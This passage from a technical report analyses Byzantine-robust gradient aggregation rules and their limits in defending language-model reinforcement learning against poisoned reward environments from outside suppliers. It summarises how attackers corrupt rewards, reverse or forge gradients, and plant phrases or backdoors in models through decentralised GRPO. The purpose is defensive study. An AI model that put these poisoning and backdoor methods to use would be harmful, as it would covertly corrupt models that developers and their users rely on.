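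In the six-gradient example, $\eta^2$ is 17 and the variance of the honest gradients is 0.024, so their product is about 0.4, which is below the squared norm of 1. For 100 gradients and $f = 10$, however, $\eta^2$ is 431, so the signal fraction of every honest gradient would have to exceed 0.997. An environment with a signal fraction of 0.1 would need almost 3,900 times as many prompts to reach that. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so Krum may work with much noisier gradients, though the proof doesn't cover them. Blanchard and colleagues also point out that the true gradient shrinks as training approaches a flat region. Once it is small compared with the noise, bad workers can exploit the noise to bias Krum's choice.

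### Rules that use more of the gradients

Krum discards every gradient but one. If the honest gradients differ only by noise, this is wasteful, because the average of 90 of them would have one-ninetieth of the noise variance of a single one. MultiKrum computes the same scores and averages the $m$ gradients with the lowest:

$$\mathrm{MultiKrum}_m(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i \in S_m} g_i$$

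where $S_m$ is the set of those $m$ gradients. With $m = 5$ in the example, it drops the poisoned gradient and averages the five honest ones, which gives exactly (1, 0). Blanchard and colleagues analysed a slower version that runs Krum $m$ times and removes the chosen gradient after each run. They left the version that scores the gradients only once as an open problem.

Yin and colleagues studied two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean sorts the $n$ values for a parameter, drops the $f$ largest and the $f$ smallest, and averages the rest:

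$$[\mathrm{TM}(g_1,\dots,g_n)]_k = \frac{1}{n-2f}\sum_{j=f+1}^{n-f} g_{(j),k}$$

Here $g_{(j),k}$ is the $j$-th smallest value of parameter $k$. In the example, the sorted values of the first parameter are −8, 0.9, 1, 1, 1 and 1.1. Dropping −8 and 1.1 leaves an average of 0.975, and the second parameter averages 0. The first average is slightly below 1 because the rule drops the highest honest value along with the poisoned one. The result would be the same if the poisoned value were −8 million.

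The protection holds wherever the bad values fall. If a bad value survives the trimming, at most $f-1$ of the values that the rule dropped are bad, so the $f$ dropped from the top include at least one honest value, as do the $f$ dropped from the bottom. Every surviving value therefore lies between two honest values.

The second rule is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the middle value of each parameter, or the average of the middle two. It gives (1, 0) in the example. The geometric median works on whole vectors and outputs the point with the smallest sum of distances to all the gradients:

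$$\mathrm{GM}(g_1,\dots,g_n) = \arg\min_y \sum_i \|y - g_i\|$$

Because these distances aren't squared, each gradient pulls on the output with the same force however far away it is. At (1, 0), the pulls of the other four honest gradients cancel in pairs. The poisoned gradient's pull, of strength one, is just too little to move the output off the honest gradient there. The geometric median is therefore exactly (1, 0), wherever the poisoned gradient lies. The geometric median has no closed formula in general, so the server approximates it step by step.

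Krum has a weakness in large models that motivated another rule, Bulyan. Suppose the noise in each of $d$ parameters is independent and has standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about $2d\sigma^2$. A vector that equals the honest average in every parameter except one, where it is off by $t$, is at a squared distance of only about $d\sigma^2 + t^2$ from each honest gradient. Krum would select it over the honest gradients as long as $t$ is below $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is about 84,000 standard deviations in a model with 7 billion parameters. The supplier of an environment can't construct such a vector, but the example shows that a gradient can be close to the others in total distance and still be far off in a single parameter.

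El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault introduced Bulyan in 2018. It first uses a rule such as Krum repeatedly to select $n-2f$ gradients, removing each one from the pool after its selection. Then, for each parameter, it finds the median of the selected values and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to it:

$$[\mathrm{Bulyan}(g_1,\dots,g_n)]_k = \frac{1}{n-4f}\sum_{i \in M_k} g_{i,k}$$

where $M_k$ contains the selected gradients with those values. The survey *Byzantine Fault Tolerance in Distributed Machine Learning* (2022) puts a bad worker's remaining leeway at the order of $1/\sqrt{d}$. Relative to a total spread of $\sigma\sqrt{d}$, this would be an error of the order of $\sigma$ in one parameter. The price is that Bulyan needs $n \geq 4f+3$ gradients, so it can't run on the example, which has one too few.

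| Rule | Cost | Needs $f$ in advance | Largest $f$ for $n = 100$ | Output in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | $dn$ | no | 0 | (−0.5, 0) |
| Krum | $dn^2$ | yes | 48 | (1, 0) |
| MultiKrum, scoring once, $m = n-f$ | $dn^2$ | yes | 49 | (1, 0) |
| Trimmed mean | $dn\log n$ | yes | 49 | (0.975, 0) |
| Coordinate-wise median | $dn$ | no | 49 | (1, 0) |
| Geometric median, to accuracy $\epsilon$ | $dn + d/\epsilon^2$ | no | 49 | (1, 0) |
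| Bulyan | $dn^2$ | yes | 24 | needs $n \geq 7$ |

The limit of 49 for MultiKrum applies to a slightly adapted version that counts one more neighbour than the original Krum. Aggregating the gradients takes much less compute than calculating them, so memory is likely to matter more. The trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median need all $n$ values of a parameter at once, so the run can't save memory by clearing its buffer after each environment, as a monitor can.

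### Measuring robustness

Yin and colleagues remark that a server that always outputs zero is immune to bad gradients and also learns nothing. A useful measure of robustness therefore has to compare a rule's output with the average of the honest gradients. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, defined such a measure. A rule $F$ is $(f, \kappa)$-robust if, for any $n$ vectors and any group $S$ of $n-f$ of them,

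$$\|F(g_1,\dots,g_n) - \bar g_S\|^2 \le \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S}\|g_i - \bar g_S\|^2$$

where $\bar g_S$ is the average of the group. The bound has to hold for every group because nobody knows which one is honest. When $S$ is the honest group, the sum on the right divided by $|S|$ is the variance of the honest gradients, or $\zeta^2$, where the heterogeneity $\zeta$ is their root-mean-square distance from their own average. The robustness coefficient $\kappa$ therefore limits the squared error to a multiple of $\zeta^2$.

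In the example, the variance $\zeta^2$ is 0.024. The trimmed mean's squared error is 0.000625, or 0.026 times the variance. The plain average's squared error is 2.25, or 94 times the variance. This error grows without limit as the poisoned gradient gets longer, so the plain average has no finite $\kappa$.

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, because the same set of gradients can arise whether the unusual ones are poisoned or come from a legitimate minority. Suppose 90 of 100 gradients are 0 and ten are 1. The honest group might be the 90 zeros, which have zero variance, so the rule has to output exactly 0. But the honest group might also be the ten ones and 80 of the zeros. Its average is then 0.111 and its variance 0.0988, so an output of 0 has a squared error of 0.0123, which is 0.125 times the variance. The same calculation for general $n$ and $f$ gives $f/(n-2f)$.

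Allouah and colleagues prove that Krum, in the version with one more neighbour, has

$$\kappa = 6\left(1 + \frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$$

The proof uses $\mathrm{Var}$ for the variance of the honest group. Krum's winner has a score no higher than the average honest score, which is at most $2(n-f)\,\mathrm{Var}$. At least $n-2f$ of the winner's $n-f$ neighbours, now including itself, are honest. The winner's average squared distance to these honest neighbours is therefore at most $2\,\mathrm{Var}\,(n-f)/(n-2f)$. The honest neighbours' average squared distance from the honest mean is at most $\mathrm{Var}\,(n-f)/(n-2f)$. Since $\|a+b\|^2 \le 2\|a\|^2 + 2\|b\|^2$, the winner's squared distance from the honest mean is at most twice the sum of these two bounds, or $6\,\mathrm{Var}\,(n-f)/(n-2f)$.

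For $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, the coefficient is 6.75, so Krum's output can be up to about 2.6ζ from the honest average. The trimmed mean has $\kappa = \frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right) = 0.84$, so its error is at most 0.92ζ. The geometric median has $\kappa = 4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2 = 5.06$. The same bound applies to the coordinate-wise median, because the two medians are the same for a single parameter and a bound that holds for each parameter also holds for the sum over all parameters.

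Allouah and colleagues show that if the server uses exact gradients and an $(f,\kappa)$-robust rule, the squared norm of the honest objective's gradient at the final model is at most $4\kappa\zeta^2$ plus a term that shrinks with the number of steps, where $\zeta$ is an upper limit on the heterogeneity throughout training. If all honest gradients are identical, the first term is zero, and training eventually reaches a point where the honest objective is flat, despite the bad gradients. The main reason to use robust aggregation is that this guarantee holds for every attack by up to $f$ participants, including attacks that nobody has thought of.

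A small $\kappa$ is less reassuring in a large model. The coefficients above don't depend on the number of parameters, $d$, but the variance adds up over all of them. If the honest gradients have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in every direction, the total variance is $d\sigma^2$. According to *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022), if nothing else is known about the gradients, the trimmed mean and the coordinate-wise median must have an error of order $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the bad fraction, while the best possible rules achieve $\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon}$. An attacker can exploit this gap by shifting every parameter by an amount that is unremarkable on its own. Rules that take into account how the gradients vary across parameters jointly avoid this, but Allouah and colleagues note that the computation they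 require grows faster than linearly in $d$.

### Nearest-neighbour mixing and the MultiKrum proof

When few gradients are bad, the lower bound $f/(n-2f)$ is close to zero, but the coefficient of Krum stays near 6 and those of the medians near 4. Allouah and colleagues propose a preliminary step, nearest-neighbour mixing, to close this gap. Before aggregation, it replaces each gradient with the average of its $n-f$ nearest neighbours, including itself:

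$$y_i = \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{j=1}^{n-f} g_{i:j}$$

where $g_{i:j}$ is the $j$-th nearest gradient to $g_i$. In the example, each honest gradient's five nearest neighbours are the five honest gradients, so all of them become (1, 0). The poisoned gradient's neighbours are itself and four honest ones, and it becomes (−0.82, −0.02). The trimmed mean of the mixed gradients is exactly (1, 0), an improvement on 0.975. Their plain average is still only 0.70 in the first parameter, and a longer poisoned gradient would pull it lower, so mixing can't replace a robust rule.

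If a rule has coefficient $\kappa$, mixing followed by that rule has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8f}{n-f}(\kappa + 1)$$

This bound goes to zero as the fraction of bad gradients does. With one bad gradient in 100, mixing lowers Krum's proven coefficient from 6.06 to 0.57. With ten, mixing raises it slightly, from 6.75 to 6.89. Mixing therefore improves Krum's proven coefficient only when fewer than about a tenth of the gradients are bad.

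Mixing did much better in experiments than its proven bound suggests. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 17 simulated machines, each with a very different mixture of digits, and tested five kinds of attack by four of the machines. Under the worst attack, Krum's best accuracy during training was 10.2%, about the same as guessing. With mixing, its worst result was 70.1%. The trimmed mean's worst result rose from 27.5% to 79.0%, and its accuracy against flipped labels alone rose from 36.9% to 94.8%. For 17 machines and $f = 4$, the proven bound for Krum is 8.7 without mixing and 23.8 with it, so choosing by the bounds would have meant choosing the worse method. A worst-case coefficient is evidently a poor guide to how a rule performs against a particular set of attacks. Allouah and colleagues suggest that an average-case analysis might capture the benefit they saw with the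 trimmed mean.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, take up the version of MultiKrum that scores the gradients once, which practitioners tend to prefer to Krum. They define $\kappa^*$ as the smallest coefficient for which a rule satisfies the inequality, so that an upper bound and a lower bound together show how much is still unknown. For MultiKrum they prove

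$$\kappa^*_m \le \frac{n-f}{n-2f}\,\min\left\{(\sqrt2+1)^2,\ \left(\sqrt{\tfrac{n-2f}{m}}+\sqrt{\tfrac{2f}{m}}+\tfrac{f}{m}\right)^2\right\}$$

The first option, with a factor of 5.83, slightly improves on Krum's 6. This improvement comes from dividing the error between the two distances in the proof more efficiently than an equal split. The second option falls as $m$ grows. For $n = 100$ and $f = 10$, it becomes the smaller of the two at $m = 39$, so averaging fewer gradients than that gives no better guarantee than Krum's. With $m = 90$, MultiKrum's coefficient lies between 0.5 and 2.62, while Krum's lies between 1.20 and 6.56.

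Krum's lower bound of 1.20 comes from a case with 49 gradients at 1 and 51 at 0. Krum has to choose a single gradient, so it outputs 0 even if the honest group contains all 49 ones and averages 0.54. This lower bound exceeds the trimmed mean's upper bound of 0.84, so the trimmed mean is provably better than Krum in the worst case at these values. The trimmed mean and MultiKrum can't be ranked this way because their ranges overlap.

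Bareilles and colleagues describe their result as the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. However, *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had already proved a guarantee for a close variant under an older criterion, $(f, \lambda)$-resilient averaging. Bareilles and colleagues add explicit upper and lower bounds on $\kappa^*$. The upper bound is loose, since with $f = 0$ and $m = n$ MultiKrum is the plain average and has no error, but the formula gives 1.

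The table lists the proven upper bounds on $\kappa$ for 100 gradients.

| Rule | $f = 1$ | $f = 1$, with mixing | $f = 10$ | $f = 10$, with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 6.06 | 0.57 | 6.75 | 6.89 |
| MultiKrum, $m = n-f$ | 1.33 | 0.19 | 2.62 | 3.22 |
| Geometric or coordinate-wise median | 4.08 | 0.41 | 5.06 | 5.39 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.84 | 1.64 |
| Lower bound for any rule | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

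On these figures, the trimmed mean without mixing has the strongest guarantee, although the experiments suggest that mixing would help it in practice.

### What the guarantees assume

All of these guarantees require a majority of honest gradients. If half are bad, they can form a cluster as tight as the honest one, and no rule can then identify the honest cluster. The majority depends on the number of gradients, regardless of their weights in the average. In the dataset of Lv and colleagues, the exact-match tasks far outweigh the summaries, but in a trimmed mean each would supply one value out of nine. A robust rule would therefore change the training mixture even if no reward were poisoned. A developer could avoid this by splitting the large environments into several gradients with equal numbers of prompts, but a poisoned large environment would then produce several bad gradients.

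The developer also needs a reliable upper limit on $f$. Suppose a second environment in the example produces (−8, 0) while $f$ is still 1. The trimmed mean drops only one of the two poisoned values, and its first parameter becomes −0.82. Setting $f$ high as a precaution loosens the trimmed mean's bound. With 100 gradients, raising $f$ from 10 to 30 increases the bound from 0.84 to 7.9. The medians don't take $f$ as an input, but they still fail if bad gradients are in the majority.

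In distributed training, $f$ is a guess about how many machines will fail or be compromised. For purchased environments, the unit of failure is probably the supplier, because one dishonest supplier could poison everything it sells. If six of 16 environments come from the same firm, $f$ has to be at least six to allow for all of them being poisoned. With 16 gradients, Krum can tolerate at most six poisoned ones, and Bulyan only three.

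The last assumption is that the honest gradients cluster. In the analyses of Blanchard and colleagues and of Yin and colleagues, all honest machines draw their data from the same distribution, so their gradients differ only by sampling noise and more data brings them closer together. With $n$ machines, $B$ examples on each and a bad fraction $\alpha$, Yin and colleagues find that the trimmed mean's final error is of the order of

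$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{B}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{nB}}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and the number of parameters. The second term is ordinary sampling error and the first is the damage that bad machines can still do. With 100 machines and a bad fraction of 10%, the two terms are equal, so protection against bad machines costs little. Yin and colleagues also show that, for strongly convex losses (which curve upwards in every direction, unlike those of neural networks), no algorithm can improve on this rate. The coordinate-wise median has an additional error of order $1/B$, which matters when each machine has fewer examples than there are machines. Both terms shrink as $B$ grows, but for environments with different tasks extra prompts remove only the noise, so $\zeta$, and with it the error that the guarantees allow, can stay large.

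## Robust aggregation tested on corrupted rewards

The guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean come from distributed training, which doesn't involve rewards. A smaller group of papers applies similar filters to reinforcement learning, mostly with simulated robots and simple control tasks, and provides the best evidence for discarding outliers. However, the filters helped most against enormous rewards or forged gradients, neither of which an environment supplier can produce under GRPO.

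### Corrupting a fraction of the episodes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption*, let an adversary tamper with individual episodes. An episode is one run through a task, like one attempt by a language model. The adversary knows the task and the learning algorithm and sees everything that has happened so far. At each step it sees the learner's action, the true reward and the next state, and may replace the reward and next state with anything. Its only limit is that it can corrupt at most a fraction ε of the episodes.

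Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can fully withstand this adversary. For any algorithm, there is a task on which, with probability at least 1/4, the final policy (the learner's rule for choosing actions) falls short of the best one by more than $\varepsilon/(2(1-\gamma))$, where γ is the factor by which a reward's value shrinks with each step of delay. The proof uses two tasks chosen so that no single policy can do well on both. By corrupting episodes of one, the adversary makes it look like the other, so the learner can't tell which task it faces, however much data it collects. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1%, this bound is 0.5 out of a possible total of 100, if the average reward per step is at most 1.

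The learner in their paper uses the natural policy gradient. Instead of averaging gradients directly, it fits a linear regression that predicts the total reward $\hat Q_i$ following an action from the gradient of that action's log-probability, and uses the coefficients as the update:

$$\hat w = \arg\min_w \sum_i \left(w \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i) - \hat Q_i\right)^2, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\hat w$$

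where $s_i$ is the state, $a_i$ the action and η the step size.

If the corrupted rewards must lie between 0 and 1, this method needs no filter. The corrupted episodes add an error of order ε to the regression, and the policy's shortfall grows with the square root of that error, so the shortfall is of order √ε. If the rewards can be of any size, a single huge one can determine the fit. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a robust regression instead of the ordinary one in their algorithm, Filtered Policy Gradient, which has a shortfall of order ε to the power 1/4.

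| Guarantee | Order | ε = 1% | ε = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower limit for any algorithm | ε | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| No filter, rewards between 0 and 1 | √ε | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Filter, rewards of any size | ε^(1/4) | 0.32 | 0.1 |

These figures leave out constants that depend on the task, so they only show how quickly each bound shrinks. Unlike Krum, neither algorithm has to be given the corrupted fraction in advance. But both guarantees assume that the total reward is a linear function of known features and that training starts from states that cover what the best policy would do. Zhang and colleagues also analyse a version that explores for itself, but its bound is of order $d^2\varepsilon^{1/7}$ for $d$ features, which is useless for a large model.

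### The SEVER filter

The robust regression is an existing method called SEVER. It works as follows:

1. Fit the regression to all episodes still in the pool.
2. For each episode, compute the gradient of its squared prediction error with respect to the coefficients $w$. Subtract the average of these gradients from each one.
3. Stack the centred gradients as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which they vary most.
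4. Score each episode by the square of its centred gradient's component along $v$.
5. If the average score is below a limit based on the variance of clean data, stop and use the current fit. Otherwise draw a threshold at random between zero and the highest score, remove every episode that scores at or above it, and return to step 1.

The six gradients used earlier to illustrate Krum also illustrate SEVER's filter. Five are honest and lie near (1, 0), and the poisoned one is at (−8, 0). Their average is (−0.5, 0), and after centring they vary almost entirely along the first parameter. The honest gradients score between 1.96 and 2.56, and the poisoned one scores 56.25. SEVER draws a random threshold between 0 and 56.25, which exceeds 2.56 about 95% of the time. It then removes only the poisoned gradient. Otherwise it removes some honest ones too. When only the poisoned gradient is removed,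 the average score falls from 11.3 to 0.02, so the filter stops in the next round for any limit between those values.

Looking for a shared direction among gradients can reveal corruption that is hard to detect from their distances to the mean. Suppose honest gradients have 10,000 parameters with independent noise of standard deviation 1, so a typical noise vector has length 100. If an adversary shifts 5% of the gradients by 20 in the same direction, their typical distance from the mean rises only to 102. But along that direction, the squared distance from the mean averages about 362 for the shifted gradients and about 2 for the honest ones.

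The filter needs many gradients to find the direction. In the proof, the regression error includes a term of order $\sqrt{d \log d / M}$ for $M$ episodes, so $M$ must exceed $d \log d$ before the term becomes small. With 7 billion parameters, that is about 160 billion episodes. Zhang and colleagues also warn that finding the top direction takes a lot of memory and time in large neural networks.

SEVER compares single episodes. A developer who applied it to whole environments would have perhaps 16 gradients to compare. If those gradients were nearly orthogonal, the direction of greatest variation would be roughly that of the largest one. SEVER would then mostly remove environments for having large gradients, whether or not their rewards were poisoned.

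### Results on simulated robots

Zhang and colleagues tested a neural-network version on six tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, such as making a simulated humanoid walk. They put SEVER inside Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The adversary corrupted 1% of episodes by reversing the sign of the rewards and multiplying them by a factor of up to 64. For each algorithm, they chose the factor that did the most damage, and they repeated every experiment with three random seeds.

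Plain TRPO did well on clean data but failed completely in all six tasks when the scale was 64. The filtered version matched TRPO's performance on clean data, with and without the attack. In a demonstration with a scale of 100, a simulated cheetah learned to run backwards under plain TRPO and forwards under the filtered version.

The filter wasn't needed at small scales. On Humanoid, the hardest task, plain TRPO performed about as well at scales of 1, 2 and 4 as on clean data. A rough calculation suggests why. If each episode pushes the policy in proportion to its reward, corrupting 1% of episodes leaves 0.99 − 0.01 × scale of the original signal and multiplies the noise variance by about 0.99 + 0.01 × scale².

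| Scale | Signal left | Noise variance | Episodes needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 1.04 times as many |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.15 | 1.3 times |
| 16 | 0.83 | 3.6 | 5 times |
| 64 | 0.35 | 42 | 340 times |

At 64, the average signal still points in the right direction, but noise overwhelms it. At 100, the signal turns slightly negative, which fits the cheetah's behaviour.

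The filter was therefore worth using where the adversary could make rewards very large, but GRPO already prevents this by rescaling rewards. A supplier who reverses the scores of a language model's attempts most resembles the adversary with a scale of 1. Zhang and colleagues also found that the filter caught a larger proportion of the corrupted episodes as the scale rose, so it worked best on the attacks that GRPO rules out.

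However, the supplier may have other advantages. Its environment could make up much more than 1% of the training data. The theory and the tests also both measure total reward, and a policy can come close to the best possible total while still containing a backdoor like the one Guo and colleagues planted.

### Filtering gradients from many agents

Federated reinforcement learning is closer to the Byzantine model. Several agents practise the same task in separate copies of an environment, and each sends its policy gradient to a server without sharing its episodes. In *Fault-Tolerant Federated Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee*, Fan, Ma and colleagues designed FedPG-BR, a filter for such a server. It tolerates Byzantine agents as long as they are in the minority.

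The filter assumes a known limit σ on how far a gradient from one honest episode can be from the true gradient, so any two honest agents' gradients are at most 2σ apart. The server finds every gradient that has more than half of all the gradients within 2σ, averages them, and picks the one closest to this average. It then keeps all gradients within 2σ of its pick and averages them. Fan and colleagues prove that the filter keeps every honest gradient and that any Byzantine gradient it keeps is at most 3σ from the true one.

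Since each agent averages many episodes, honest gradients usually lie much closer together than 2σ. The server therefore tries a smaller distance first:

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{V}{B}}, \qquad V = 2\log\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

for $n$ agents with $B$ episodes each, where δ is the probability that some honest gradients fall outside the limit. With ten agents, 64 episodes and δ = 1%, the distance is 0.97σ. If too few gradients survive, the server goes back to 2σ.

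To bring the squared norm of the true gradient below a target $q$, each agent has to sample a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{1}{q^{5/3}}\left(\frac{1}{n^{2/3}} + \alpha^{4/3}\right)$$

where α is the Byzantine fraction. For a single honest agent the bracket equals 1. For ten honest agents it is 0.22, and if three of the ten are Byzantine it rises to 0.42. On this reckoning, the bad agents roughly double the sampling cost but cooperation is still worthwhile. The constants make the picture less favourable. In the bound on the final gradient, the term due to three Byzantine agents is more than 100 times the sampling error of the ten agents.

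FedPG-BR did better in experiments than those constants suggest. Fan and colleagues used ten agents, three of them Byzantine, and averaged the results of ten runs. Some attackers sent random vectors, some took random actions instead of following the policy, and others multiplied their correct gradients by −2.5. In the HalfCheetah task, plain averaging did worse under each attack than a single honest agent, and agents acting at random prevented two standard algorithms from learning at all. FedPG-BR performed about as well as it did with ten honest agents. Colluding attackers who knew the filter and tried to stay just within its limits made it only slightly worse.

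The attack's effect depends heavily on the multiplier of −2.5. If the seven honest gradients all equal $g$, the average becomes (7 − 7.5)/10 = −0.05 times $g$, so the attack cancels nearly all progress. With a multiplier of −1, the average would be 0.4 times $g$ and still point the right way. A poisoned environment under GRPO can reverse its gradient, but it can't make the gradient 2.5 times as long just by increasing the rewards, and it can't make the model act at random.

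In *Decentralized Federated Policy Gradient with Byzantine Fault-Tolerance and Provably Fast Convergence*, Jordan, Grötschla and colleagues (2024) found that plain averaging often withstood noisy rewards, rewards with randomly flipped signs and agents acting at random in simple tasks such as CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. To show a benefit from robust aggregation in CartPole, they therefore used stronger attacks, in which attackers sent large noise vectors directly or chose gradients that cancelled the honest ones. In LunarLander, a harder task where the agent lands a spacecraft, agents acting at random were enough to break plain averaging. Corrupted experience can therefore be dangerous without forged gradients, at least when the attacker also controls the actions.

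The method removes the central server. Each agent keeps its own copy of the policy, applies a robust aggregation rule to the gradients it receives, and exchanges parameters with the others so that the copies don't drift apart. Each round of exchange halves the largest distance between the copies held by a large group of honest agents, so ten rounds shrink it about a thousandfold. The method tolerates Byzantine agents only if they make up less than a quarter of the total. In tests with three attackers among 13 agents, it performed almost as well as plain averaging did with no attackers.

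The version with a trusted server is more relevant to a developer who trains on bought environments, because the developer already has such a server. In most steps, the server updates the policy using only a small batch that it samples itself. It collects and filters the agents' gradients only occasionally, when each agent supplies a large batch. The analysis by Jordan and colleagues suggests that in the small-batch steps, the bias from filtering would outweigh the benefit of more data. The method also assumes only that the average squared noise is bounded, whereas FedPG-BR assumes that the noise in an honest gradient never exceeds σ.

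Both papers assume that all honest agents face the same task, which Fan and colleagues list as a limitation. *MMPG* comes closer to a mixture of environments. Cao and Lai trained five agents to navigate to five different landmarks, with a separate reward for each, and combined the gradients using the geometric median. When two agents sent reversed or random gradients, the median achieved a higher average reward than an ordinary policy gradient. This is encouraging, but the landmarks are variations on one task. The convergence proof also assumes that each honest agent's gradient, multiplied by the number of agents, is a good estimate of the gradient for all agents together. That would be false for environments that teach unrelated skills.

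### Voting between separately trained policies

FedPG-BR withstood the attacks its designers tested, but Fang, Wang and Gong (2025), in *Provably Robust Federated Reinforcement Learning*, found that malicious agents could defeat it by coordinating forged updates to change the direction of the aggregate. With nine malicious agents out of 30, FedPG-BR's reward in CartPole fell from 500 to 101.4. In LunarLander, the reward under coordinate-wise median aggregation fell from 219.3 to −33.3.

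The defence is to train several policies. The server assigns each agent to one of $K$ groups using a hash of its identity number, a calculation that always puts the same agent in the same group. Each group trains its own policy, combining its members' gradients with a robust rule such as the median or FedPG-BR. When the system has to act, every policy proposes an action. If there is a fixed list of possible actions, the system takes the most common proposal. If actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint, it takes the geometric median of the proposals.

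Suppose that without an attack the winning action would get $v_x$ votes and the runner-up $v_y$. In the worst case, each malicious agent is in a different group and switches that group's vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The result therefore can't change as long as the number of malicious agents is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{v_x - v_y - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

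where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. If all five groups agree, the vote withstands two malicious agents. For continuous actions, the bound requires $m$ malicious agents to number fewer than half the groups. The output then moves by at most $2w(K-m)/(K-2m)$, where $w$ is the largest distance between any policy's original proposal and the original output. With five groups this is 2.7$w$ for one malicious agent and 6$w$ for two.

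The proof counts a whole group as compromised if it contains even one malicious agent. It therefore doesn't require honest gradients to cluster, unlike the guarantees for Krum and the trimmed mean, and it doesn't depend on how the agent attacks. Fang and colleagues exclude attacks that manipulate environments or rewards because they consider them often impractical, but the same voting argument would apply to a poisoned reward.

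In the main tests, 30 agents were split into five groups. Nine agents were malicious, far more than the two the theorem can cover, but the ensemble still restored FedPG-BR's CartPole reward to 500. When malicious agents acted at random in an inverted-pendulum balancing task, the trimmed mean scored 152.7 on its own and 1,000 within the ensemble. Groups that used a plain average remained vulnerable, so voting alone didn't produce these results. Perhaps separately poisoned policies make different mistakes and outvote each other, but the theorem doesn't explain the results.

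A language-model developer could assign all the environments from one supplier to the same group, so that a dishonest firm could corrupt only one vote. With five groups, the developer would have to run five models for every answer, and the guarantee would have to hold for each token. A more basic difficulty is that the agents in these tests all learn the same task, while environments teach different things. If only one supplier sells spreadsheet tasks, four of the five models won't have practised with spreadsheets and could outvote the one that has. Voting can't distinguish between a skill and a backdoor that only one model has learned. The heterogeneity test by Fang and colleagues doesn't address this, since it only added a little random noise to the rewards for the same task.

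### When the participants exchange text

Of the papers here that test attacks, only *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) trains language models, and it uses no robust aggregation. It studies decentralised GRPO, where several computers, or nodes, train models together. The nodes exchange only the text of their attempts, because sending gradients for a large model would require a lot of communication. Each node then scores all the attempts and computes its own update.

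A malicious node can submit an attempt that reaches the right answer but also contains something unwanted. The scoring program checks only the format and the final answer, so the attempt earns a full reward. GRPO raises the probability of every token in it, including the unwanted ones. In experiments with 1.5-billion-parameter models and one malicious node out of four, an arbitrary planted phrase appeared in almost all the honest models' attempts after about 40 steps. A similar attack on coding tasks succeeded more than half the time.

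Krum can't help in this arrangement because no node receives a gradient from another. A node could compute a separate gradient for each contributor's attempts, but the malicious attempts get honest scores and consist mostly of correct solutions, so their gradients may look ordinary. Blagoev and colleagues therefore propose two defences that examine the text. The first calculates how likely the node's own model would be to write each attempt, and rejects the very unlikely ones. It mainly suits nodes whose models have the same weights. The second asks a language model to judge the attempts. These defences stopped every attack except one that made correct solutions needlessly long, and stopping that one requires a limit on length.

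The probability check would be useless for a bought environment, since the developer's own model writes the attempts and will assign them high probability. Judging the text can still reveal unwanted behaviour that earned a high reward, even if the gradient looks ordinary.

### The missing experiment

Two searches of arXiv on 4 December 2026 found no direct test of Krum or trimmed means on gradients from different environments in language-model training. The nearest result for Krum was the MultiKrum analysis by Bareilles and colleagues, which concerns distributed learning in general. The searches didn't cover other websites or news reports, and a lab may have run such a test without publishing it.

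A direct test would need environments that teach different skills and at least one reward that plants a specific behaviour. It would also have to measure that behaviour separately, because total reward might not reveal it.

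## The case for plain averaging when honest sources differ

Robust aggregation rules treat a gradient's distance from the majority as evidence against it. That makes sense when all honest machines draw examples of one task, but environments differ by design. A developer buys a spreadsheet environment because the coding environments don't teach spreadsheets, so its gradient should point in a different direction. Its distance from the others is therefore weak evidence that its reward is poisoned. The plain average includes every honest gradient, and a few poisoned ones can't move it far unless they are unusually large.

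### Failures without an attacker

Suppose three honest environments each train a skill that depends on a different parameter, with gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The plain average is (0.33, 0.33, 0.33), which improves all three skills. But two of the three values for each parameter are zero, so the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean with $f = 1$ are both (0, 0, 0), and the model learns nothing under either rule even without an attack.

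Krum fails differently, because it selects the shortest gradient when the gradients are all orthogonal. The squared distance between any two is then the sum of their squared norms, so the shortest gradient is closest to the others. Under GRPO, an environment whose tasks the model always solves has a gradient of zero. Krum would choose that gradient, and the model would not be updated.

Gradients in a large model overlap more than in these examples, but the problem is general. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that existing robust aggregation rules can fail to converge when workers hold different kinds of data, even if every worker is honest.

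### An error that more data can't remove

A robust rule is guaranteed a squared error of at most $\kappa\zeta^2$, so its error can reach $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times the heterogeneity $\zeta$. Extra prompts reduce only the part of $\zeta$ that comes from sampling noise.

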